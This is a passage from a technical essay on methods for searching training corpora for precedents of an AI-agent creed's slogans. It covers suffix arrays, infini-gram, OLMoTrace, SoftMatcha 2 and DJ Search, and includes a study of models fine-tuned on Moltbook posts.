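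Searching for the human slogans also tests the search tool. If it can't find "Property is theft", its failure to find the tenet is little evidence that the tenet is absent from the data.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "memory is sacred" occurs 1,150 times and that none of 19 swapped versions occurs more than 300 times. These counts would suggest that people use the tenet as a set phrase, because if nothing set it apart from its swaps, it would rank first only one time in 20. If several swaps occurred more than 1,150 times, the tenet's count would be unremarkable. The searcher should draw the replacement words at random from a list of words with suitable frequencies, because it is easy to pick silly ones that make phrases nobody uses.

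The controls should also share the creed's style, because the prompts in *Mind Viruses* drifted into much the same vocabulary whatever their subject. One prompt promoting German hegemony included the claim that the agent's architecture "now resonates with the Iron Foundation of Ordered Civilization". A message about whale conservation referred to an insight "still trembling from the deep". Text like this will resemble a lot of spiritual writing on the web. A researcher could ask a similar model for slogans on an unrelated subject, such as whales, and check whether they match the corpus as well as the creed does.

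Searches for claims and structures need controls too. For structure, one can check the same list of parts against organisations that have nothing to do with the creed. The Scouts serve as this control for the five general parts of Crustafarianism.

### Settling the queries before the search

The more queries someone runs, the more likely they are to find a striking match by accident. If each of 20 unrelated queries has a 5% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The figure would be lower for spelling variants of one tenet, because they are closely related. But the church has at least three published lists of tenets, and each tenet can match at three levels, so there are many more queries to try.

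Switching levels is the more serious problem. A searcher who finds no trace of "Serve Without Subservience" might settle for an essay about dignity at work, and then for any institution with loyal but independent servants. Each step makes a match easier to find, until the search can hardly fail and finding a match is uninformative.

For this reason the searcher should write down the following before running anything:

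- the version of the creed and its date;
- the full list of queries and controls;
- the level at which a match will count, including which parts of a claim or structure an older text must have;
- the corpus and the cut-off date.

It is fine to add a query afterwards, as long as the report of the search identifies it as an addition.

Searchers should also choose phrases by a rule, since picking the most quotable lines favours lines that sound familiar. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* recorded the first and last day on which each phrase of one to five words appeared on Moltbook, ignoring phrases that occurred only once. With similar records, a searcher could take, for instance, every phrase that first appeared in the church's opening week and that at least ten different agents used. Counting agents is safer than counting posts, because about 16% of the post embeddings in *The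 Moltbook Files* were exact duplicates, which came from agents posting from templates.

### Text from after January 2026

An open corpus that includes pages crawled after January 2026 may contain the doctrine itself. A search would then find a word-for-word copy of the tenet rather than an earlier version. Lewis dates the first item on Moltbook, a welcome post by the site's own agent, to 27 January, and the first posts by outside agents to 28 January. A cut-off of 26 January therefore excludes everything from the site and all news about it.

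The safest date to use is the day a crawler collected the page. A publication date printed on the page is weaker evidence, because an owner can edit an old page without changing its date. If a crawler collected the page after the cut-off, the searcher needs an archived copy from before the cut-off. The four corpora that Liu and colleagues indexed for their 2024 paper, including the Pile and Dolma, are old enough to need no date filter.

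Some copies are easy to recognise because they name their subject. Fortune (2026), for example, mentioned the church's five tenets and "The Book of Molt" on 6 February. Other copies look like ordinary documentation. OpenClaw Directory has a page for a software package that turns each tenet into a function. "Memory is Sacred" becomes a log from which nothing is ever deleted, and "The Shell is Mutable" becomes recovery after a crash. A reader who found an undated copy of that page could easily mistake it for an engineering manual that inspired the creed.

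Removing every page that contains "Moltbook" or "Crustafarianism" would help, but it would miss pages that use the tenets without naming the church. A date filter is also incomplete because it lets through OpenClaw's files from November 2025 to January 2026, which belong in the search of the agent's context.

Moltbook's posts are also likely to spread into future corpora. *The Moltbook Files* reports that one public archive holds 2.73 million of them, and that agents posted 13,352 links to moltbook.com in the first 12 days, more than to any other site. Because crawlers follow links, these could increase the site's presence in future crawls, according to the study. An agent whose model trained on such a crawl could recite the five tenets without having visited Moltbook, so its creed would not be an independent invention.

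### What training on Moltbook did to a model

*The Moltbook Files* tested some effects of such training directly. The researchers further trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the titles and text of about 232,000 Moltbook posts. They trained it at three strengths, using one, two or three passes through the data and increasing the number of adjustable parameters each time. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way on an equal number of Reddit posts.

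They then measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. They also asked the model open-ended questions and had another model, DeepSeek-3.2, score the answers from 1 to 100 for alignment, roughly whether they were free of harmful intentions.

| Training | TruthfulQA, % correct | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 36.6 | 93.1 |
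| Moltbook, low strength | 23.1 | 90.6 |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2 | 80.0 |
| Moltbook, high | 18.7 | 92.5 |
| Reddit, low strength | 20.9 | 92.5 |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit, high | 21.4 | 86.9 |

Truthfulness fell by almost half after training on Moltbook posts at high strength, and by nearly as much after training on Reddit posts. The study therefore concludes that the decline is a general effect of training on social media rather than of agent-written text in particular.

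The evidence on alignment is weaker. The paper describes a consistent decline on Moltbook, to between 70 and 80, but in its results the lowest Moltbook score is 80.0 and the 75.0 is a Reddit score. The model with the most Moltbook training scored almost as well as the original model. The medium-strength scores also have margins of error of about 15 points, and all of these results come from one base model and one judge.

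The experiment did not test whether the models had learned the creed. Religious posts were a small part of the data, so the models may not have learned it. The researchers have released the trained models, so this would be easy to test by asking the original, the Moltbook versions and the Reddit versions to found a religion for AI agents, many times each, and counting how often "Memory is Sacred" or a rewording of it comes up.

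## Exact search: infini-gram and OLMoTrace

Search engines for training data sort the corpus once, then look up each phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary, by opening it near the middle and moving forwards or backwards. A program that instead read the whole corpus for each of the 20 spellings of "Memory is Sacred" would go through several trillion tokens 20 times.

### Sorting every position in a text

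A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. The string "aabaca" has six suffixes, which start at positions 0 to 5. Its suffix array lists those positions in the alphabetical order of the suffixes.

| Place in the sorted list | Starting position | Suffix | Letter just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | a | c |
| 1 | 0 | aabaca | none |
| 2 | 1 | abaca | a |
| 3 | 3 | aca | b |
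| 4 | 2 | baca | a |
| 5 | 4 | ca | a |

The suffix array is therefore 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. The suffix "a" comes first because a string sorts before any longer string that begins with it, as "car" comes before "carpet". A compressed index described below uses the last column, which is not part of the suffix array.

Each "a" in the text starts a suffix that begins with "a", and sorting puts those suffixes side by side. To count them, a program only has to find the two ends of the group. It first checks place 3, where "aca" begins with "a", so the group reaches at least that far. It then checks place 5, which holds "ca", and place 4, which holds "baca". Both are past the group, so the group ends just before place 4. A similar search finds that it begins at place 0. The count is 4 − 0 = 4, and the array also gives the positions of the four letters: 5, 0, 1 and 3.

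Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so doubling the length of the text adds only one step. A list of 1.4 trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

### infini-gram

Liu and colleagues built their engine, infini-gram, on tokens instead of letters. Each token takes seven bytes, two for its number and five for its entry in the suffix array. The index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes about 10 TB, and one machine with 128 processors built it in two days. The older method stored a table of counts for every n-gram of a given length. A table of 5-grams for the same corpus would take 28 TB and could not give the count of "Without context there is no self", which has six tokens.

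The engine splits large corpora into pieces of at most 500 billion tokens, searches the pieces at the same time and adds up the counts. Counts can also be subtracted, so someone with one index of a new corpus and another of only the pages in it crawled after 26 January 2026 could subtract the second count from the first to get the number of matches from before Moltbook.

Reading from disk takes most of the time, and a long phrase needs hardly more reading than a short one. On RedPajama, counting a phrase took 20 milliseconds on average for two tokens and 19 for a thousand. Counting all 20 spellings of the tenet would take less than half a second. A small file records where each document begins, and another holds details such as its source and web address, so a searcher can go from a match to the page and try to date it.

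The 2024 paper covers four open corpora: Dolma (3 trillion tokens), RedPajama (1.4 trillion), the Pile (380 billion) and C4 (200 billion). Together they contain 5 trillion tokens, but much of the text is repeated. RedPajama includes a C4 portion of about 365 million documents, and both RedPajama and the Pile contain arXiv papers, GitHub code and Wikipedia articles. Adding up a slogan's counts from the four corpora therefore counts some pages several times. For old religious and philosophical writing, the most useful parts of the Pile are probably its 66,981 documents from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and its 63,875 from the philosophy archive PhilPapers.

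A query that combines several phrases with AND can return a count of zero even when matching documents exist. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, when one part of the query has more than 50,000 matches, the engine estimates the count from a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it. Suppose 50 million documents contain one phrase and 500 of those also contain the other. The sample takes one document in a thousand, so it would miss all 500 about 60% of the time. Users can raise the sample to 500,000, which would cut that risk to under 1%. A search for "covenant" and "corrigibility" needs the larger sample, because "covenant" almost certainly has far more than 50,000 matches in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

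### infini-gram mini

An index several times the size of the text becomes too expensive for a collection as large as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with about a petabyte (1,000 TB) of text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a compressed relative of the suffix array called the FM-index, which biologists often use.

An FM-index stores the last column of the table above instead of the text. Before sorting, the program adds an end marker that sorts before every letter. This adds a row at the top of the list, and the letter before the marker is the final "a" of "aabaca". The column then has all the letters of "aabaca" in a different order, and a program can rebuild the text from it. The program can also use the column to count how often a phrase occurs, working backward from the phrase's last letter. To count "ba", it takes the four suffixes that begin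 with "a" and checks the letters before them, which are c, none, a and b. There is one b, so "ba" occurs once. Putting the same letter in front of two suffixes doesn't change which sorts first, so the program can work out by counting letters that this b begins the suffix "baca", at place 4. The letter before "baca" is an a, so "aba" also occurs once.

The index saves space by giving common characters shorter codes, so that a character takes up about 2.1 bits on average instead of 8. It also stores only one in every 32 entries of the suffix array and recalculates the others as needed. In total, the index is 44% of the size of the text. For the Pile, that is 0.59 TB, compared with about 2.7 TB for infini-gram at seven bytes per token.

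The index saves space by compressing the text, so splitting the text into tokens first, which is itself a form of compression, would gain nothing. It uses raw bytes instead, the numbers in which computers store characters, so a query can match part of a word. The query "emory is sacred" finds both "Memory is sacred" and "memory is sacred", which would probably fail in a token index because "emory" on its own breaks into different tokens. But matching parts of words also brings in irrelevant results. A search for earlier uses of "riya", the Islamic term for acting for show that one Moltbook agent brought into the discussion of software security, would return every page that mentions the name Priya.

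| | infini-gram | infini-gram mini |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the index | 5 trillion tokens | 83 TB |
| Counting a short phrase | up to 20 milliseconds | up to 0.4 seconds |
| Counting a very long one | 19 milliseconds (1,000 tokens) | 8 to 25 seconds (1,000 bytes) |
| Fetching a page of 3,000 characters | milliseconds | 1.8 to 4.5 seconds |
| Finding pages that contain two phrases | practical | impractical |

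The figure of 83 TB comes from *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu 2025), the dissertation of infini-gram's lead developer. An earlier version of the paper by Xu and colleagues covered 46 TB. The larger collection consists of the Pile, DCLM-baseline (a 17 TB selection of web pages), and all seven Common Crawl releases from January to July 2025. All of its text predates Moltbook, so searches need no date filter. But Common Crawl's releases are unfiltered, and developers usually discard much of that text before training, so a match there shows that a page existed by mid-2025 but not that any developer trained on it.

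Results can vary a lot between corpora. Xu and colleagues checked how much of several well-known AI tests had leaked onto the web. They cut each test passage into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and calculated

$$\eta = \frac{\text{pieces that occur at least once in the corpus}}{\text{all pieces}}$$

They called a passage "dirty" if η was at least 80%. For SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, 2.7% of the passages were dirty when checked against the January 2025 release of Common Crawl, 33.0% against the next release, and 40.1% against DCLM-baseline. Someone who searched only the January release would have wrongly concluded that the passages were rare on the web.

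A related index, Infini-News, covers 1.36 billion news articles from August 2016 onwards. Users can limit a search to a range of years, which would make it easy to exclude everything from 2026, but the years refer to when a crawler collected an article, which can differ from when it was published. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* also notes that an article containing a term twice counts twice. Outside access was still awaiting clearance when the university wrote that page.

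### Tracing a whole sermon

Infini-gram requires the user to choose which phrases to search for. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) automates that choice. It takes an answer written by an OLMo model and finds the stretches that occur word for word in that model's training data, which for OLMo 2 32B Instruct contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. If an agent running on this model wrote a 400-token sermon about the five tenets, OLMoTrace would process it in five steps.

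1. It finds every stretch of the sermon that occurs at least once in the training data. A stretch may not run past a full stop or a line break, may not begin or end in the middle of a word, and may not be part of a longer stretch that also qualifies.
2. It keeps the least probable stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the sermon, which makes 20 stretches for 400 tokens. The probability of a stretch is the product of the frequencies of its tokens, the same product that gives the expected number of chance matches.
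3. For each of the 20 it fetches up to 10 extracts from the training data. If more than 10 documents contain the stretch, it picks 10 at random.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and it merges extracts that are from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the whole sermon as the query, and colours them by high, medium or low relevance.

If the sermon contains the church's line "In the beginning was the Prompt", the first step would find "In the beginning was the", because the training data must include many copies of John's Gospel. It would ignore "the beginning was the", which is part of that longer match. If "was the Prompt" also occurs somewhere in the data, say in a programmer's joke, the first step would keep it as a separate match, because the phrase extends one word past the first match.

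The second step would then probably discard the Bible phrase, which has only five words, all of them common. With the made-up frequencies used earlier, "memory is sacred" has a probability of 1 in 10¹¹, while a stretch of ten tokens, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, has a probability of 1 in 10³⁰. Liu's dissertation reports that the stretches the tool keeps are 10.4 tokens long on average, so a three-word tenet could hardly reach the top 20. OLMoTrace is good at finding borrowed passages that nobody thought to look for, but a searcher should still look up the slogans themselves in infini-gram.

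The developers first tried keeping the longest stretches, but selecting by length alone favours long runs of ordinary words. When they switched to the least probable stretches, the average relevance of the top five documents rose from 1.37 to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 3.

The third step picks ten documents at random, so it can miss the oldest source. If 1,000 documents contain a phrase and 999 of them quote the remaining one, the original has a 1% chance of being picked.

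### Finding the longest match with one lookup

A text of 400 tokens contains 80,200 stretches (400 × 401 ÷ 2). Looking up each one would take far too long, so the tool does a single lookup for each starting point.

The method also works on the toy string "aabaca". Suppose the query is "abc", which isn't in the string. A binary search still finds where "abc" would belong, between "abaca" at place 2 and "aca" at place 3. The query shares its first two letters with "abaca" and its first letter with "aca", so the longest prefix of the query that occurs in the string is "ab". No other suffix needs checking, because one that shared more opening letters with the query than both neighbours do would have to sort between the query and one of those neighbours, and no suffix does.

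For the sermon, the tool looks up everything from "In the beginning was the Prompt" to the last word. The training data almost certainly doesn't contain all of that, so the lookup ends between two neighboring passages in the sorted index. If these begin "In the beginning was the Programmer" and "In the beginning was the Pub", for example, the longest match is "In the beginning was the". The tool repeats this from the start of every other word, cutting a match short where it would run past a full stop or end in mid-word. It then goes through the matches from left to right and drops any that ends no later than the one before it.

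Looking up a token takes about 40 steps in each of the index's 12 parts, with two disk reads per step, or about 960 reads in total. The developers' disks can do 80,000 reads a second, so 400 tokens should take about 4.8 seconds. In a test on 98 conversations with OLMo models, the tool's first three stages took 4.46 seconds on average, for answers that averaged 458 tokens. The tool may be slightly faster than estimated partly because it skips tokens that don't begin a word.

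### What the relevance scores measure

The developers also measured how relevant the top-ranked documents were to the answer. A document scored 0 if it was about a different topic, 1 if its topic was too broad, 2 if it covered the right topic in a slightly different context, and 3 if it was a direct match. One human expert rated the documents from an early version of the tool. The first document averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o's ratings of the same documents averaged 1.73 and 1.28, and mostly agreed with the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73). The developers then used GPT-4o to tune the tool. In the final version, the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, and 63.3% of the first documents scored 2 or higher.

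The final scores are therefore one model's ratings, and the developers had adjusted the tool to raise them. The scale also measures relevance, which is different from precedent. For a sermon on "The Heartbeat is Prayer", a page about timers in agent software would score well, while a page about monastery bells might score 0 or 1 even though it would be the more interesting find. Anyone looking for the origins of a doctrine should also read the documents marked as low relevance.

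### A line from a Tolkien story

One example in the OLMoTrace paper resembles the problem of tracing agent creeds. A user asked OLMo for a story in the style of Tolkien, and it wrote one that included "I'm going on an adventure". OLMoTrace found the same words in a piece of hobbit fan fiction. The paper presents this as a way to reveal the potential source of expressions that look creative.

The example is convincing evidence that the phrase was not new, but much weaker evidence of where OLMo got it. Bilbo shouts the line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction was presumably quoting the film, as many other pages do. OLMo could have learned the line from any of these pages, not just the one the tool happened to show.

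Liu and colleagues warn users not to conclude that the matching documents caused the model's answer, or that they show the answer to be correct. The tool relies on the assumption that documents sharing wording with an answer are likely to have influenced it, but does not test this. Training-data attribution methods, which try to estimate influence, were too slow for trillions of tokens.

OLMoTrace also does not search an agent's context, so it may show old web pages for a phrase that the agent copied from its SOUL.md.

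The length of the matches also depends on how the agent's software chooses each token. In the infini-gram paper's experiments, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, continued documents from the Pile. Its text shared longer runs with the corpus than human writing does when it always took the most probable next token, but the runs were about as long as in human writing when it picked at random among the more probable tokens. Larger models had slightly longer runs. A control text for the sermon should therefore come from the same model with the same settings.

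### Which models the tool covers

OLMoTrace launched in April 2025 with three models, including OLMo 2 32B Instruct. It runs in the Playground, a website where people can try models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 released a new family of models in November 2025, and *Olmo 3* promises "full traceability back to training data". Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Ai2's statement that Olmo 3 integrates with OLMoTrace, with Olmo 3-Think (32B) as the example. In December 2025 Ai2 added two Olmo 3.1 models and pointed users to the same Playground, but its announcement does not mention tracing. The simplest way to check whether a model supports tracing is to ask it a question there and see whether a "Show OlmoTrace" button appears below the answer.

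None of this covers the commercial models behind most well-known agents. OLMoTrace would work for any model, but setting it up requires all of that model's training data. The core code is free to use, so people could build a similar tool for the few other models with public training data, such as Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus.

### Where exact search breaks

A difference in punctuation is enough to prevent a match. The church's "Partnership, not slavery" has a comma, but an older pamphlet might have used a dash or no punctuation. Line breaks can also prevent a match, and they are harder to notice. Plain-text books from Project Gutenberg traditionally start a new line after about 70 characters, or roughly 12 words. If a corpus keeps those breaks, one will fall inside a three-word phrase about one time in six, and inside a ten-word phrase about three times in four. An exact search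 with ordinary spaces will miss those cases, so also searching for short pieces of the phrase makes it easier to find precedents in old books.

Tokenisation causes problems mainly at the edges of a phrase. The engine tokenises the query without the text that surrounds the phrase in a document. An opening quotation mark or bracket in the document can change how the first word is split into tokens, so the search misses that occurrence. Running the same query in infini-gram mini is a good check, because it indexes bytes instead of tokens.

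OLMoTrace's rule about full stops makes it poorly suited to creeds, which tend to consist of short sentences. It can match the gloss "What is written persists. What is forgotten dies." only as two separate stretches, and neither is likely to be among the 20 it keeps. The tool would therefore probably not show a page with both sentences side by side, though such a page would be a remarkable find. Infini-gram lets a searcher enter both sentences as one query, full stop included.

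Common phrases have the opposite problem, since they match unrelated pages. Xu and colleagues found that "Where do you buy vegetables?", a question from a test of common sense, matched unrelated dialogue in DCLM-baseline. Such matches made up between 1% and 3.1% of their dirty passages, depending on the corpus, and occurred when the test question was very short, as slogans often are.

An exact search for a long passage fails if a single word has changed, but cutting the passage into pieces, as Xu and colleagues did, helps. A passage of 50 five-letter words yields 42 overlapping pieces of 50 characters, and changing one word near the middle spoils nine of them. The other 33 still match, so η is 79%, just short of "dirty" but clearly not a coincidence. The method would suit the church's creation story, which is long enough to cut up, but not "Memory is Sacred", which is only 16 characters long.

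Exact search misses translations. "La memoria es sagrada" is the same tenet in Spanish but has no word in common with the English. Even a single borrowed term can have several spellings. Scholars often write "isnād" with a line over the a, and a search for "isnad" does not match that spelling. A searcher can add translations and spellings by hand but can't list every way of phrasing an idea. Finding the unlisted ones takes approximate matching or a comparison of meanings.

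### When the index holds everything the model read

For OLMo, the index holds the model's own training data, so a match shows that the model was trained on the phrase. If infini-gram finds no copy of "Serve Without Subservience" in any spelling, the model did not get those exact words from its training data. It either composed the phrase or took it from its context.

An index of this kind also includes the post-training data. In the test on 98 conversations, 96.7% of the documents that OLMoTrace retrieved came from pretraining data and 2.4% from post-training data. Post-training data makes up only about 0.035% of the tokens, so it was retrieved roughly 70 times as often as its size would suggest. The conversations were ordinary chats, and Liu notes that the shares depend heavily on the topic, so the shares for a creed could be quite different.

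Someone could take advantage of this by giving an OLMo agent the default OpenClaw files, asking it many times to found a religion, and looking up every tenet it writes in the complete index. The search would show whether each tenet's wording is in the training data, which nobody outside Anthropic can establish for a creed by Claude. The result would apply only to OLMo's religions, since a model with different training data might well repeat a phrase that OLMo had to invent.

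Even here, the count for a phrase can be lower than the number of times the model trained on it. The developers left out of the index any mid-training source that the pretraining data already contained, so a phrase from such a source appears once in the index although the model may have trained on it in both stages.

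## Searching for rewordings and shared ideas

A program that searches for "Memory is Sacred" can find "Memory is holy" only if it can measure how close two words are in meaning, and most such measures use embeddings.

### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that a program learns from the words that tend to appear nearby. "Holy" and "sacred" both turn up in sentences about places, books and days, so they end up with similar lists. If each list is an arrow in a space with 300 dimensions, words with similar uses have arrows that point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures this:

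$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u_1v_1+u_2v_2+\dots+u_dv_d}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. As a made-up example with only two numbers per list, suppose "sacred" is (3, 4), "holy" is (4, 3) and "seasonal" is (4, −3). Each arrow has length 5, so "sacred" and "holy" score (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96, while "sacred" and "seasonal" score (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0.

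*SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to search for whole phrases. For each word of the query, it lists every word in the vocabulary that is similar enough, then finds the places in the corpus where words from those lists follow one another in the query's order. A search for "Theorem 1" also finds "Lemma 5", and "John was born in" also finds "Edward had died in". The search is fast because it compares embeddings only within the vocabulary, not across the whole text. But the index needs about 20 TB of memory for a corpus of a trillion tokens.

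### SoftMatcha 2

Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, replaced that index with a suffix array, the sorted list of positions that infini-gram also uses. A suffix array can look up only one phrase at a time, and a five-word slogan would have 24.3 million variants if each word had 30 acceptable options.

SoftMatcha 2 avoids most of these lookups by building the variants from left to right. For the query "olympics gold medal" it works as follows.

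1. It lists the words similar to "olympics", such as "olympic" and "paralympics", and drops any that never occur in the corpus.
2. It extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", which gives pairs such as "olympic silver", and again drops the pairs that never occur.
3. It does the same with words similar to "medal".

Dropping a pair loses no matches, because a phrase can't be in the corpus if its first two words never appear there together. With this and two smaller shortcuts, each extra word in the query multiplies the number of lookups by 2.30 on average, compared with 5.17 without the shortcuts. Five extra words therefore mean about 64 times as many lookups, rather than about 3,700 times.

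The tool scores each variant by combining the cosine similarities of its words:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\log_{\beta}\left(1+\sum_i\left(\beta^{\,1-c_i}-1\right)\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between the i-th word of the query and the i-th word of the variant, and β is 10,000. One of the paper's examples compares "gold medal" with "bronze medals", where "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" have 0.85.

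1. The two words fall short of a perfect match by 0.37 and 0.15.
2. Raising 10,000 to those powers gives about 30.2 and 3.98. Subtracting 1 from each leaves 29.2 and 2.98.
3. Adding these together with the 1 in the formula gives about 33.2.
4. The logarithm of 33.2 to base 10,000 is 0.38, so the similarity is 0.62.

The worst match largely determines the score, and the second mismatch lowers it by only 0.01, from 0.63 to 0.62. The first SoftMatcha used the lowest similarity and ignored the rest, so for the query "silver medal" it could not rank "gold medal" above "gold medals". Adding up the shortfalls would instead penalise a phrase heavily for having several small changes. It would give "bronze medals" 0.48 and place "Player 1" closer to "Theorem 1" than "Lemma 2" is.

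SoftMatcha 2 can also match phrases with extra or missing words. It multiplies the similarity by a factor below 1 for each such word. The factor is close to 1 for words like "the" and much lower for words that carry more information. In FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, "importance of the machine learning" occurs 103 times. The more natural "importance of machine learning" occurs 12,662 times, and the tool gives it a similarity of 85.4% to the first phrase.

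A single exact query can be misleading. In the same corpus, "Olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times, so someone who searched only for the plural would have found less than 1% of the mentions. However, a person still has to read the tool's results, because it ranks "olympics silver medalist" (84.8%) above "olympic gold medallist" (82.0%), which is the right medal in British spelling.

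Half of the soft searches on this corpus took less than 90 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 278 milliseconds. The index and text take up 21.6 TB, so few people could run it at home. The public web demo covers corpora of up to hundreds of billions of tokens. Queries can have at most 12 tokens, which is enough for any of the five tenets but not for a sermon.

By default, the tool returns the 20 most similar phrases, lowering its similarity threshold until it finds 20 or the threshold reaches 0.45. Matches near that limit are poor. For example, "natural language software" has a similarity of 0.446 to "natural language processing". Of 400 test queries, 362 produced a full list, so getting 20 results for "Memory is Sacred" would mean very little by itself, and the searcher should run control phrases through the same tool.

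### What soft search adds to exact search

Yoneda and colleagues tested whether soft search finds leaked test questions that exact search misses. They took 2,564 questions from seven AI tests and cut each into overlapping pieces of ten tokens, much as Xu and colleagues had done with pieces of 50 characters. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its pieces had a match in FineWeb-Edu. For soft search, a match required a similarity of at least 0.6.

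Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and soft search flagged 36 more. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real leaks and seven to be false alarms. For 18 of the 29, the corpus had the same question with a small change, such as an added comma. For the other 11, it had the same question with different numbers. One test question asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus has the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution.

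Soft search therefore raised the number of leaks found by about 9%. The increase may be this small because people rarely reword test questions when they copy them, or because the tool misses heavier rewordings. The test can't show which, because nobody read the questions that neither method flagged. People probably reword ideas more freely than exam questions, so the 9% is weak evidence of how many extra precedents soft search would find for a creed.

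A second test measured how well the tool handles deliberate rewording. The researchers took 400 sentences of 20 to 50 words from a collection of 10,000 documents, had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in different words, and checked whether each search method ranked the original document first.

| Method | Original document ranked first |
|---|---|
| infini-gram, using four-word pieces | 65.5% |
| First SoftMatcha | 74.5% |
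| BM25 | 82.8% |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 84.3% |
| SoftMatcha 2 with extra weight for rare words | 85.8% |

BM25, which matches words rather than meanings, comes within two points of SoftMatcha 2. A long sentence usually keeps a few rare words when rewritten, and these are often enough to identify the source among 10,000 documents. Exact search also succeeds in almost two-thirds of cases, so GPT-5.4 must often have left runs of four words intact. All of these figures would be lower for a three-word tenet in a corpus of billions of documents.

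### Where word-by-word matching fails

SoftMatcha 2 compares one word with one word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", an example Yoneda and colleagues give. A search for "Memory is Sacred" could find "memory is holy", but it would miss "keeping the record is a holy duty", which has a different number of words in a different arrangement.

Searches can also return phrases that mean the opposite of the query, because opposites tend to appear in the same kinds of sentences and so have similar embeddings. In a German corpus, a search for "I love books, but" returned "I hate books". In French, a negated version of "je mange de la viande" ("I eat meat") had a similarity of 69.7% to the original, while a version with "consomme" ("consume") had only 63.2%. A search for "Serve Without Subservience" might similarly return a phrase that recommends serving with subservience. Such a phrase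 is not a precedent for the claim, but it might be worth noting, since new slogans are sometimes written in reply to old ones.

Each word also has only one embedding, regardless of context. "Shell" has the same embedding whether it means a crab's covering, an artillery round or a program in which people type commands. An Italian search for "generally owned by" returned a phrase meaning "usual characteristic", because "proprietà" can mean either ownership or a characteristic. The English vocabulary is limited to 400,000 words, so a coinage like "Crustafarianism" has no embedding.

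### DJ Search

With SoftMatcha 2, a person has to choose the phrase to search for. DJ Search checks a whole text, as OLMoTrace does, but also finds close rewordings. Lu, Sclar and colleagues built it to measure how much of a text one could assemble from pieces of existing web pages (*AI as Humanity's Salieri*, 2024).

OLMoTrace does only one lookup per starting word, but that shortcut doesn't work for rewordings, because a reworded passage could be anywhere in an alphabetical list. DJ Search instead moves two markers through the text, one at each end of the stretch it is checking. With a minimum length of five words, it would handle the church's line "In the beginning was the Prompt" like this.

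1. It checks "In the beginning was the" and finds a match, so it moves the end marker one word to the right.
2. It checks "In the beginning was the Prompt". If there is no match, it moves the start marker one word to the right.
3. It checks "the beginning was the Prompt", and continues in this way to the end of the text.

Every check moves at least one marker forward, so a text of 400 words needs at most 800 checks, although it contains 78,606 stretches of five words or more. The method assumes that if a stretch has no match, any longer stretch with the same starting point has none either. This is always true of exact matches but only roughly true of rewordings, because DJ Search scores those by an average, and a close match at the end of a long stretch can make up for a poor one at the beginning. The scan can therefore skip a few matches.

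For each stretch of the text, DJ Search first looks for an exact match with infini-gram. If there is none, it looks for rewordings by comparing meanings, but only in the documents that BM25 ranks as most similar to the whole text, because comparing the stretch with all 900 million documents in the corpus would take too long. BM25 ranks documents by shared words, so the search might miss a monk's essay that makes the same point as an agent's sermon in entirely different words.

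That comparison uses Word Mover's Distance. DJ Search drops words like "the" and "is", pairs each remaining word of one phrase w with the most similar word of the other phrase v, and averages the similarities:

$$D_{w\to v}=1-\frac{1}{|w|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(w_i,v_j)$$

It then does the same in the other direction and takes the larger of the two distances. A phrase counts as a match if this distance is below a fixed threshold.

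Suppose that w is "what is written persists" and v is "what the scribe recorded endures". (The similarities here are made up.) "Written" and "recorded" have a similarity of 0.7, and "persists" and "endures" have 0.8, so the distance from w to v is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The distance from v to w also includes "scribe", whose closest match is "written" at 0.4. This lowers the average similarity to 0.63 and raises the distance to 0.37, which is the distance used. Without the second direction, a long passage could match a short phrase just by containing its words among many others.

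The formula does not depend on word order. "What is written persists. What is forgotten dies" and "What is written dies. What is forgotten persists" contain the same words, so the distance between them is zero, although the second contradicts the tenet. Anyone using the tool on a creed has to read each match to see what it claims.

### What changes when rewordings count

Lu and colleagues compared passages from human-written novels with passages that language models, including ChatGPT, Llama 2 Chat and OLMo, wrote from the same opening sentence. For each text, they calculated the share of words that are not part of any stretch of at least L words matching the RedPajama corpus. They added up these shares for all values of L from a minimum upwards and called the total the Creativity Index. For human texts older than the corpus, they first removed every document that copied, quoted or cited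 the text, so that it would not count as its own precedent.

| Measurement (novel writing) | Exact matches only | Rewordings included |
|---|---|---|
| How far the human index exceeds the models' average | 52.2% | 102.5% |
| Human lead over OLMo in unmatched words, for stretches of 11 or more | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| Fall in a model's index after training on human feedback | 30.1% | 8.9% |

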